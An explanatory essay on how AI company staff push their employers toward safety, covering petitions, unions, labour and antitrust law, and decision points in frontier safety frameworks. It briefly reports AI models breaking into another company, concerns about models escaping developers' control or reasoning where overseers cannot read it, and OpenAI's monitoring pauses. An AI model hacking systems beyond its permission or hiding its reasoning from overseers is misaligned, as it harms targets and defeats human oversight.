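# Safety advocacy by AI researchers inside their own workplaces, and what it has achieved

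## What workplace safety advocacy is and where AI companies make decisions

Workplace safety advocacy is the effort of an AI company's staff, alone or together, to make their employer reduce the risks of its systems. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over the dangers of the technology, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta discussed how to respond in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. This account comes from *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by the New York Times reporters Isaac and Conger, whose newspaper saw one of the Anthropic group chats. The longer version of the story, in The Irish Times, relies on a dozen employees, six of whom described the requests for a pause. Twelve people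 is a small sample for companies this size, and those who talk to reporters are probably among the more worried.

All four are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risks that worry these employees include models helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and models escaping their developers' control.

The definition excludes two related activities, the first of which is a safety team's assigned work. An engineer who tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack is doing her job, but she becomes an advocate when she argues for holding the model back longer than her managers plan to. The two are hard to separate in practice because many people took safety jobs partly to argue from within. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game", in which people who worry about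 AI take jobs in companies, governments and think tanks.

Campaigning by outsiders is different from workplace advocacy, even when the goals are similar. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, may have wanted much the same as some of the people inside, but he had no job there to withhold and no access to internal plans. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, includes academics, students and campaigners as well as employees, and several of the successes he counts, such as the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, were aimed at governments. His findings therefore apply only partly to employees. Some staff actions are also borderline cases. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, describes a letter in which employees asked the American government, rather than their own managers, for tools to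 slow AI if needed. This is workplace advocacy only to the extent that it also puts pressure on the signatories' employers.

### From private persuasion to public departure

The mildest form of advocacy is private persuasion, such as writing a memo or telling a manager that a test came out badly and the schedule should change. Staff groups let researchers share information and agree on what to ask for. Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced one such group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, in September 2026. It aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. A petition shows how many people support a demand and names them, and it may stay inside the company or go to the press.

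Refusing work directly affects the employer, because the employee stays on the payroll but declines a project. When many employees refuse together, it becomes a strike. About 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018, though over sexual harassment, not AI. The next step is to threaten to resign unless the company changes course. The last is to leave publicly, which means quitting and using the attention to explain why.

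These steps are ordered by how openly staff confront the company, not by how effective they are. An executive might worry more about one irreplaceable scientist quietly threatening to leave than about a petition with a thousand names. People also skip steps or take several at once.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that members of an organisation that is going wrong have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and object, which he called voice. When people leave without explanation, managers can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. Employees who object can explain the problem, but managers have little to lose by ignoring them if they believe that nobody will leave. An employee who threatens to resign combines the two responses by stating the complaint and warning that they will leave if managers ignore it.

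Hirschman expected easy exit to weaken voice. In his example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses the people who could have pointed out what had failed. An AI company could lose its internal critics in the same way if its most worried researchers leave first. But exit can also prompt voice, as it did in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest. Coxon's resignation seems closer to the East German case. Isaac and Conger quote a message in which a colleague wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Other researchers then spoke out under their own names.

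Hirschman's theory needs some adjustment for employees because he thought largely of customers, whose complaints a seller has reason to welcome. A manager has authority over an employee who complains and may see the complaint as disloyal, so a loyal employee may well say nothing.

How much a company listens depends on bargaining power, which Belfield defines as the ability to make the other side worse off if it doesn't agree, while bearing one's own losses. He thought AI researchers had a good deal of it because their employers could not easily replace them, their salaries showed that demand exceeded supply, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity more than companies that sell to a few large clients. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that each researcher had real power because there were too few of them, and that the best thing they could do was "vote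 with their feet". Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

Belfield thought the lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements, which limit what staff may reveal even after they leave, weakened the researchers' position. He expected their advantage to shrink if training programmes produced many more researchers, or if companies moved from research towards routine implementation. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still attributes staff influence to scarce talent, but cites Belfield for it. The labour market conditions of 2020 may not apply to every kind of AI worker now.

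### Who decides what

Much of what outsiders know about authority inside these companies comes from their safety frameworks, the published policies that state which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is fairly typical, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be.

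OpenAI uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Listed senior officers and an internal advisory group may propose changes to it, and the legal department runs the process. Ordinary employees are not listed. Anthropic and Meta publish their own frameworks, which may divide authority differently.

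A company makes the decisions that matter for safety at several points, and different people hold the power at each one.

**Research agenda.** Research leaders, headed by a chief scientist, usually decide which problems the company works on. Individual researchers have more say in this than in any other decision, because they propose projects and choose which teams to join. Decisions can be easy to influence at this stage because nobody has yet put much time or money into the alternative.

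**Computing budget.** Top executives and research heads decide how to divide up the processors. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for resourcing the safety work it requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Transformer credits safety researchers with winning significant computing power for alignment research, which tries to make models act as their developers intend, but names no company and gives no amount.

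A **training run** is the period in which the company's computers adjust the model, and senior leaders decide whether a large run starts. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Teams lower in the hierarchy handle smaller pauses. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Arguing for such a rule before it existed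 would have been advocacy, but employees who follow it are doing assigned work.

**Safety testing.** Specialist teams design and run the tests, then pass the results to reviewers. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that can ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. Management appoints its members for one-year terms. Management also decides which testing teams exist, which can be contentious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and the company's reply that the team remains. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. Employees may also report suspected breaches of the policy through an internal channel.

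**Release.** A release decision is a company's choice to launch, delay, restrict or cancel a model. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board of directors can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and OpenAI promised in its *update on safety and security practices* to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. By November 2026 the company had added earlier reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to outside customers. An advocate has more than one chance to object, but the chief executive is still the person to convince.

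**Contracts.** Senior executives and sales divisions choose the customers. Employees have no formal vote, but they may have one in practice if the work depends on them. Belfield analyses military AI as a game in which three players, government, management and staff, must all agree. He suggests that government and management may have thought they were the only players until 2018, when Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video.

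**Lobbying.** Executives and their policy staff decide what the company asks of legislators. Employees at other companies have changed such positions. Belfield cites American companies that took public stands on gay rights largely because their staff pressed for it. Employees have a harder time influencing an executive's private political spending, because no internal committee has to approve it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, for example, backs Leading the Future, a network of political funds that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

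### Why influence is hard to prove

The relevant measure of what advocacy achieved is its counterfactual influence, the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the advocacy. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so the difference has to be inferred, and the evidence for inferring it is poor.

Executives make most of these decisions in private, and the employees who know what happened often cannot discuss it. Even outside assessors with unusual access are limited in what they can publish. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, began work inside OpenAI in November 2026. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

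Executives may also have already agreed with their staff. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with rivals. This may not have been a response to staff petitions. Business Standard's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* also reports that Altman had said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing, meaning deliberate control over the speed of development, with White House officials. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently called for companies to coordinate a slowdown as needed. Staff may have persuaded both men long before, both men may have reached the view by themselves, or they may have emboldened the staff.

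Other events in the same weeks can also explain a company's decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its August measures to a July incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Either would be sufficient reason for caution even in a company with no activists. A company's own explanation is not conclusive, since managers rarely like to publicize that they gave in to staff pressure, but any claim of staff influence has to show why the stated reasons don't fully explain the decision.

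Regulators and the press also influence what companies decide. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research in which several groups brought about change together. Work by non-profit organisations on police use of facial recognition fuelled pressure from employees and investors, and the 2020 protests against racism increased that pressure. It may not make sense to divide the credit among these groups if each depended on the others.

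Rivals mostly push companies to move faster. In 2026, Chinese competitors, planned stock-market listings and the fear that an agreed pause would breach antitrust law all gave American companies reasons not to slow down. Advocacy might therefore succeed by preventing a larger acceleration, even if no slowdown is visible. It might also work when a manager drops an idea because she knows how her team would react. Neither effect leaves much of a record, so a list of public victories could understate what staff achieve. Such a list also gives staff too much credit for decisions that executives wanted anyway.

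Judging any particular case therefore means asking what staff wanted, what changed, and what else could explain the change. The demand matters because almost any later event could seem to satisfy a vague call for caution, while a request to drop a named contract either succeeds or fails. The change has to be something the company did, and a promise is weaker evidence. Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part, even when the demand is precise and the response is quick. In April 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre that they feared was developing autonomous weapons with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. One would expect the same reply whether the boycott had changed the university's plans or the university had never planned such work.

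## The case for organising collectively inside the company

In the months after Jacob Coxon resigned, worried employees argued over whether to leave too or stay and fight. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, heard from organisers on both sides. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026), he reported that those who planned to stay were increasingly interested in labour organisation, and he argued for it.

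He has an informal kind of union in mind. It could start with two employees and a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", and anyone who finds "union" too hostile could call it a research council. The group would ask management questions, make demands and, if necessary, refuse work together. He doesn't expect AI staff to hold a government-run election or bargain over a contract for the whole workforce.

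The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already doing something like this. It began as an unofficial side project, according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, who announced it, spoke to people wondering whether they too should leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Alexander writes that the Coalition supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise them.

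Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes a broader case for dissent, which staff can act on without organising. In an episode from the same month, on why AI companies need people who make trouble for them, he asks staff to object loudly when their company behaves badly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He wants journalists and outside experts to press the companies at the same time, because events may move too fast for legislation.

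The argument for organising is that companies cannot easily replace their researchers and find a group harder to dismiss than one person. A group that lasts can also hold executives to their promises. Finally, the staff of rival companies might agree on limits that their employers cannot, though someone could accept the rest of the argument and still reject this step.

### Why a company would listen

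Alexander contrasts AI researchers with the baristas who tried to unionise Starbucks. He argues that labour disputes turn bitter where an employer could sack and replace all the organisers, so workers there need lawyers at every step. Good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. If a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made much the same point in May in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, which describes researchers who can command billion-dollar pay packages and calls their labour one of the main ways to influence the industry while there is no legislation.

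Wiblin's explanation has less to do with strikes. He thinks many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear it will be harder to keep and hire talent if their staff come to see them as the bad guys. The first reason works only if the people in charge are open to persuasion, whereas a threatened strike could work on a cynical executive.

Wiblin's current test case is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately circulated. By his account, the bill would let Washington halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court and established an imminent risk. Any order would lapse after 45 days, and the bill would override most of the main state laws on frontier AI. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to say that the company should not push the bill, and predicted that its policy team would probably see reason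 if they kept up the pressure. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law, but when Wiblin wrote, it had offered states only the power to set standards for evaluators and to regulate kill switches, not to stop a dangerous model. Critics outside the company had already attacked the draft fiercely, so even this partial concession is poor evidence of staff influence.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) may provide a better example, based on internal Slack messages. The episode began on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a company blog post on AI policy. Because the messages were written at the time, they are better evidence than later memories of who objected and when, though they are weaker evidence of what lawyers, investors or other executives were telling the president, Greg Brockman,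 in the same weeks.

Scarcity protects some employees much better than others. As Lovely notes, Google fired 50 people in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, and the company carried on. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, counts close to 400,000 technology workers who had lost their jobs since the start of 2025, and reports that Meta let go of around 10% of its workforce in May 2026. Recruiters and software testers at AI companies face that labour market, while leading researchers are in a different one. A large staff group would therefore depend on a few of those researchers being willing to risk a great deal for demands that their colleagues helped to write.

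Researchers' high salaries reflect their bargaining power but also discourage them from using it. Lovely thinks big technology companies have mostly kept unions out by offering generous pay and benefits. Many AI staff also own shares, so they would lose money if a slowdown hurt the share price. Scarce skills give researchers leverage, but those who love building the most capable systems could use it to demand more computing power and faster launches rather than more caution. The case for organising therefore needs evidence of what staff want as well as how much power they have.

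### Getting past the first few signatures

An employee who objects alone can lose her standing with her manager, or her job. If two hundred colleagues join her, the company can hardly punish them all, and it cannot attribute the complaint to one person's temperament. But somebody has to object first, and the second and third people to join take nearly as large a risk.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem in 1978, using rioters as his main example. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten researchers are considering signing a letter. One will sign alone, the next will sign after one other person has, the next after two, and so on up to the last, who will sign only after the other nine. The first researcher signs, then the second, then the third, until all ten have signed.

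If the second researcher is a little more nervous and wants to see two names rather than one, the letter stops after the first signature, because everyone else now needs at least two. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of signatures has fallen from ten to one.

A manager who received the second letter would probably conclude that only one eccentric employee had a complaint, although the two groups hold almost identical opinions. A failed petition is therefore weak evidence that staff were content. A very successful one can also mislead, since some late signers may care more about standing with their colleagues than about the demand.

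Organisers can lower the threshold for joining by allowing anonymous signatures, which make signing early less risky and still count towards the total that undecided colleagues see. About a quarter of the signatories on an early list for the July 2026 letter on pacing were anonymous (267 of 1,134). Someone trustworthy has to check that anonymous signatories work where they claim to. Anonymity also weakens the threat, because an executive can't tell what she would lose if she doesn't know whether the anonymous signatories are her best scientists or recent hires.

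Milder wording also lowers the thresholds. The pacing letter asked for preparations to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the danger. He judged that the organisers had included about as much as they could without losing signatories. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this. In the threshold model, it matters because people with high thresholds may be waiting for one another without realising it.

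A conditional pledge deals with the problem more directly. Each researcher privately tells an intermediary how many others must sign before he or she will. The intermediary finds the largest group in which everyone's condition is met and publishes all the names at once. In the second letter, that group is all ten people, because each would have nine co-signers and nobody requires more than nine. The pledge spares nervous researchers from having to sign while the list is short, without making anyone braver. If the most reluctant person required ten co-signers, which is impossible in a group of ten, the other nine could still sign without him.

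A simpler version sets the same threshold for everybody, so that a letter stays secret until it has 200 signatures. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses a related method for sexual assault reports, holding each one until a second person names the same perpetrator. Similarly, American workers can petition for a union election once 30% of the proposed group have signed cards, and the government agency that collects the cards does not show them to the employer.

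Conditional pledges work best for signatures, because an intermediary can publish names automatically but cannot make researchers walk out. Someone who pledged to strike if 200 others did may still decide not to, and if the others suspect this in advance, their own pledges mean less. The company may also learn who has signed up, particularly if people do so on company laptops.

### November 2023

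AI staff have successfully used the threat of mass resignation at least once, to get a chief executive reinstated. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later more than 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 had soon signed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, despite having voted to remove Altman. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

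The letter probably contributed, since its demand was specific and the board granted most of it within two days. The board would have gained very little by keeping its authority over a company with no staff. But the employees had powerful allies. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. Other investors wanted him back, and a planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt while he was gone. It is hard to say whether the letter or the investors' pressure would have worked alone.

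The episode also fits the threshold model. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was among the first to sign, so everyone below her could see that signing was safe. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed most of the risk of leaving. Helen Toner, who lost her board seat, later said that staff had heard the company would collapse unless Altman came back, and that some were afraid to cross him. In a campaign to delay a profitable model, staff would face opposition from senior management and have no rival employer promising to hire them all.

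This is awkward evidence for people who want staff to make companies safer. The board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and the staff's most effective collective action overruled it. But that doesn't make the letter a vote against safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Many signatories may have thought that the directors had explained themselves badly and were about to destroy the company. The letter showed how much power the staff had when nearly all of them wanted the same thing, and that they could use it to weaken oversight of the chief executive.

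### Holding executives to their promises

Mass threats are rare, and a lasting group would spend most of its time on smaller matters. Alexander suggests that it press companies to hire, by a set date, the independent evaluators they promised in September 2026. It could demand figures on how a company divides its computing power, and the information needed to measure the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. It could also defend members against unfair discipline, which became a concern after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October.

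His argument about promises is also meant to appeal to executives. A company that says it will stop at a certain danger has trouble convincing anyone, because nobody inside can enforce the promise and the people who made it can drop it. A staff group that would investigate and protest breaches makes the promise more believable. An honest chief executive who wants regulators or rivals to trust her might therefore welcome the group, much as a borrower who intends to repay benefits from a contract that punishes default.

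DeepMind's history shows what can happen when nobody enforces a promise. Lovely recounts that before selling the company to Google in 2014, its founders turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, partly because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to one, but the board met only once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. A staff group might have kept asking when the board would next meet, though the raise might also have persuaded its members to stop.

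To enforce a promise, the group needs to know when the company is likely to break it and have some way to penalise the company if it does. Staff at OpenAI can already ask for summaries of test results, which helps with the first, and a group could request them before every release instead of relying on individuals to ask. Penalising the company is harder when the promise is vague. Staff can see whether an evaluator has a desk in the building by 1 March, but people who have read the same evidence can honestly disagree about whether safeguards are "adequate", and some of the group will probably side with management.

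### What American labour law protects

The most basic of Alexander's legal claims is right. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. If two researchers jointly ask for better staffing on their team, the company may not fire them for asking. If it does, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order it to take them back and pay their lost wages. The Board cannot fine the company, and a contested case can take years.

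The Act covers fewer people than Alexander's account suggests, because it excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such things carry real weight. Any one of these powers is enough. A research lead who runs a team of six and decides their raises almost certainly counts, but a senior scientist with no reports probably doesn't, even if colleagues follow their advice out of respect.

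The courts have also excluded managers, who shape and carry out the employer's policies. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that a university's professors were managers because they effectively controlled its courses, grading and admissions standards. The Act protects professionals, and most researchers who only advise on what to build should keep that protection. But a company could cite *Yeshiva* against scientists who set its research agenda. The Act may therefore not protect some of the employees with the most leverage, those whose departure would most harm the company.

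To be legally protected, staff also need to show that their demand is linked to their own working lives. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court let employees campaign on political questions such as the minimum wage, but said that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees. Two health-care cases resemble the situation of AI staff. In *Misericordia Hospital Medical Center* (1980) a federal appeals court protected a nurse who helped write a critical report on her hospital, because poor staffing affected the nurses' work as well as the patients. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) the labour board refused to protect two nurses who reported excessive heat in a nursing home to the state, because it thought they were acting only for the residents.

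By that standard, a demand to hire more people for an overworked testing team looks fairly safe, and a demand to cancel a model because it might help terrorists looks doubtful. Alexander recognises this and recommends starting with safety issues that are also workplace issues, such as audits, whistleblower protection and safety staffing. He thinks the best issue is recursive self-improvement, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs, and colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe might still join a campaign about that. He also considers arguing that the end of the world would be bad for working conditions, but concedes that this would probably fail. Meta's staff have a more conventional grievance, plainly about how the company treats them at work. Bansal reports that over 1,600 of them signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models.

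Legal protection also depends on the method. If researchers walk out together over working conditions, the company cannot legally fire them for striking, although it can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for vacancies. If they come to work, draw their pay and decline one project, their refusal counts as a partial strike, which is generally not protected. Yet refusing one dangerous project is probably what most safety-minded staff would want to do. Public criticism is also risky. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229*, a 1953 case about a television station, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Researchers who handed out leaflets saying only that their company's model was dangerous might lose protection for the same reason.

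Politics affects all of this because each president appoints the labour board's members and its general counsel, who decides which cases go forward. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* describes a Republican-led board that, in December 2026, had enough members to decide cases again and might reconsider several precedents. Stanford's resident assistants, students who help run its dormitories, withdrew their petition amid a threat to a 2016 decision that gave student workers at private universities the right to bargain. An AI staff group with a weak test case might face a similar choice. An informal group avoids a union election, but a member the company fired would still have to take her complaint to the same agency.

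Alexander replies that a strike wouldn't depend mainly on legal protection. Employees can strike over anything if they accept that the company may fire them, and he thinks no AI company would dare to fire dozens of top researchers at once with the whole country watching. That is plausible for top researchers. A junior engineer on a work visa, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with her job, needs legal protection much more, and she may reasonably want to know which of her demands it covers before she signs.

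The rules differ outside the United States. Lovely reports that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise in May 2026, largely because of military contracts, and were the first at a frontier AI company to do so. Bansal interviewed a Meta employee in London who had started recruiting for a British technology union after concluding that the alternative was to quit.

### Agreements between the staff of rival companies

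The most ambitious part of Alexander's proposal addresses competition. An executive who would like to slow down can object that a rival would then get there first. Companies could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and how fast they improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could coordinate. Altman, however, said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

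Alexander suggests that staff could make the deal instead, because the law is more lenient towards agreements between unions than agreements between companies. Suppose OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which may let the model do more of its reasoning where people cannot read it. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The researchers then call their friends in the Anthropic staff group and ask whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If they would, neither company has to fear that the other will race ahead. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build one, but Alexander hopes that the deal would give the rest of the industry, or a government, a standard to adopt.

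Labour has an antitrust exemption, which Congress created in the Clayton Act of 1914 and strengthened in 1932. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read the statutes to protect a union that pursues its own interests and does not combine with non-labour groups. The second condition is harder to meet here.

In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the US Supreme Court considered an electricians' union in New York City that had persuaded local contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members. The manufacturers, in turn, had agreed to sell only to contractors that employed its members. Wages and profits rose, customers paid more, and manufacturers elsewhere lost the city as a market. The Court said the union could lawfully have done much of this on its own, but had lost its exemption from antitrust law by joining with businesses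 to control the market.

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the principle to rival employers. A small coal company claimed that the miners' union had agreed with the large operators to impose high wages across the industry, including on small mines that could not afford them. The Court said that a union may seek the same terms from every employer if that is its own policy, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one set of employers to impose those terms on the others.

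Under these cases, researchers at the two companies in Alexander's looped transformer example may have a narrow defence if they work out a common position themselves, for reasons connected with their jobs, and each group presses only its own employer. The defence weakens if the demand has nothing to do with working conditions. It probably fails if Altman suggests the phone call, or if Anthropic's management promises its staff that it will hold back if they get OpenAI's staff to strike. Alexander admits that the example may "straddle the border of legality", and that much depends on whether it looks like a disguised deal between the two chief executives.

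This is a serious difficulty because he recommends the tactic especially to employees who trust their leaders. He says they should organise to give an already virtuous company more options when antitrust law restricts what its executives can do. But the more the executives want the deal and help to arrange it, the more it resembles Allen Bradley. Labour law creates a similar problem, since it forbids an employer to dominate or finance a group that negotiates with it over working conditions. A friendly chief executive could make the "research council" unlawful by setting it up herself.

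An informal group also gives up some legal cover. The courts have developed a further antitrust exemption for agreements that unions reach with employers through collective bargaining. In *Local 189 v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court let butchers' unions limit the hours at which shops sold meat, because those hours were closely tied to the butchers' own working hours. A union with a contract might use this exemption to defend limits on unsupervised overnight training runs, if its members had to staff them. A group that has no bargaining relationship with the employer cannot easily use it, as a union found in *Connell Construction Co. v. Plumbers and Steamfitters* (1975). Alexander notes that official unions get stronger exemptions but face closer scrutiny when they stray from workplace matters.

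Another option is a single agreement covering a whole industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores how such bargaining, and boards that set industry standards, could give workers more power over AI in the workplace. American employers generally have to consent before a union can bargain with several of them at once, so AI staff could not impose an industry-wide agreement on reluctant companies.

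If the deal went to court, Alexander expects that the publicity would help and the penalties would be weak, and he thinks the case might not finish before human-level AI arrives. He seems to underestimate the legal risk. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and a judge may order the participants to stop long before the trial ends. The risk of being personally sued would also make every researcher who was considering joining more reluctant.

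Under Pennington, people may also jointly lobby the government, even for a policy that would reduce competition. Employees of rival companies can therefore ask Washington together to limit the speed of AI development with far less legal risk than if they agreed on a limit themselves.

The companies may also stop needing their staff for this. In September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord that says they will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety thinks it could serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. An accord without the force of law would not stop private parties from suing. But if the meetings go ahead without trouble, executives could negotiate the limits openly, and staff groups would be more useful for checking that their own companies kept to them.

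### Whether automation will erode the leverage

The case for organising depends on companies needing their researchers, who are trying to build systems that can do research. Lovely writes that if they succeed, they will be the first to lose their leverage, and everyone else will lose theirs afterwards. Alexander thinks this could begin as early as 2027 and urges staff to act soon, because they may never have as much power again.

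Experts disagree about the timing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to a summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi, in *AI #194*, describes many people bringing their forecasts forward after the report, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now has a baseline scenario in which humans lose control of the pace of AI research in 2027. thezvi thinks people have overreacted, and he advises readers to prepare also for life to look mostly normal in 2029. When Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil that month, they disagreed less than their host had expected. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than even odds that an explosion in AI capabilities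 will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

AI tools could increase researchers' leverage for as long as the tools depend on them. If the tools double what a researcher gets done in a week, the company loses twice as much progress when she strikes for a week, provided that the work really does stop without her. Researchers could then lose most of that leverage quite suddenly once the models can work unattended. A company that expected this would have a reason to stall, agreeing to talks and committees until it no longer needed the researchers' consent.

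The order in which jobs are automated also matters. thezvi notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that pattern lasts, companies may still need safety researchers after automating much of the work that makes models more capable. That would help safety researchers keep their jobs but add little to their bargaining power over the pace of development, because if the safety team alone went on strike, the company would move just as fast with fewer people checking the results. To slow development, the group has to recruit the engineers who build and train the models, while the company still depends on them.

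## The case for persuading managers privately and through technical work

Many safety researchers would rather make themselves useful to their managers than threaten them. They think executives listen to colleagues who understand the systems, bring solutions and don't exaggerate. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a researcher can have a lot of influence as a trusted technical adviser whom decision makers consult about whether a danger is real. The adviser has to dismiss unfounded concerns, because otherwise nobody will listen when she reports a serious one.

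Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to doubt that safety staff could change much. He had assumed that a company would already be taking any safety measure that made money and wouldn't allow one that didn't. But large companies delegate decisions to many busy people, each of whom looks after one part of the business, and hardly anyone is responsible for finding what they all miss. Some safety measures that nobody opposes will take years, or never happen, unless the safety team does the work.

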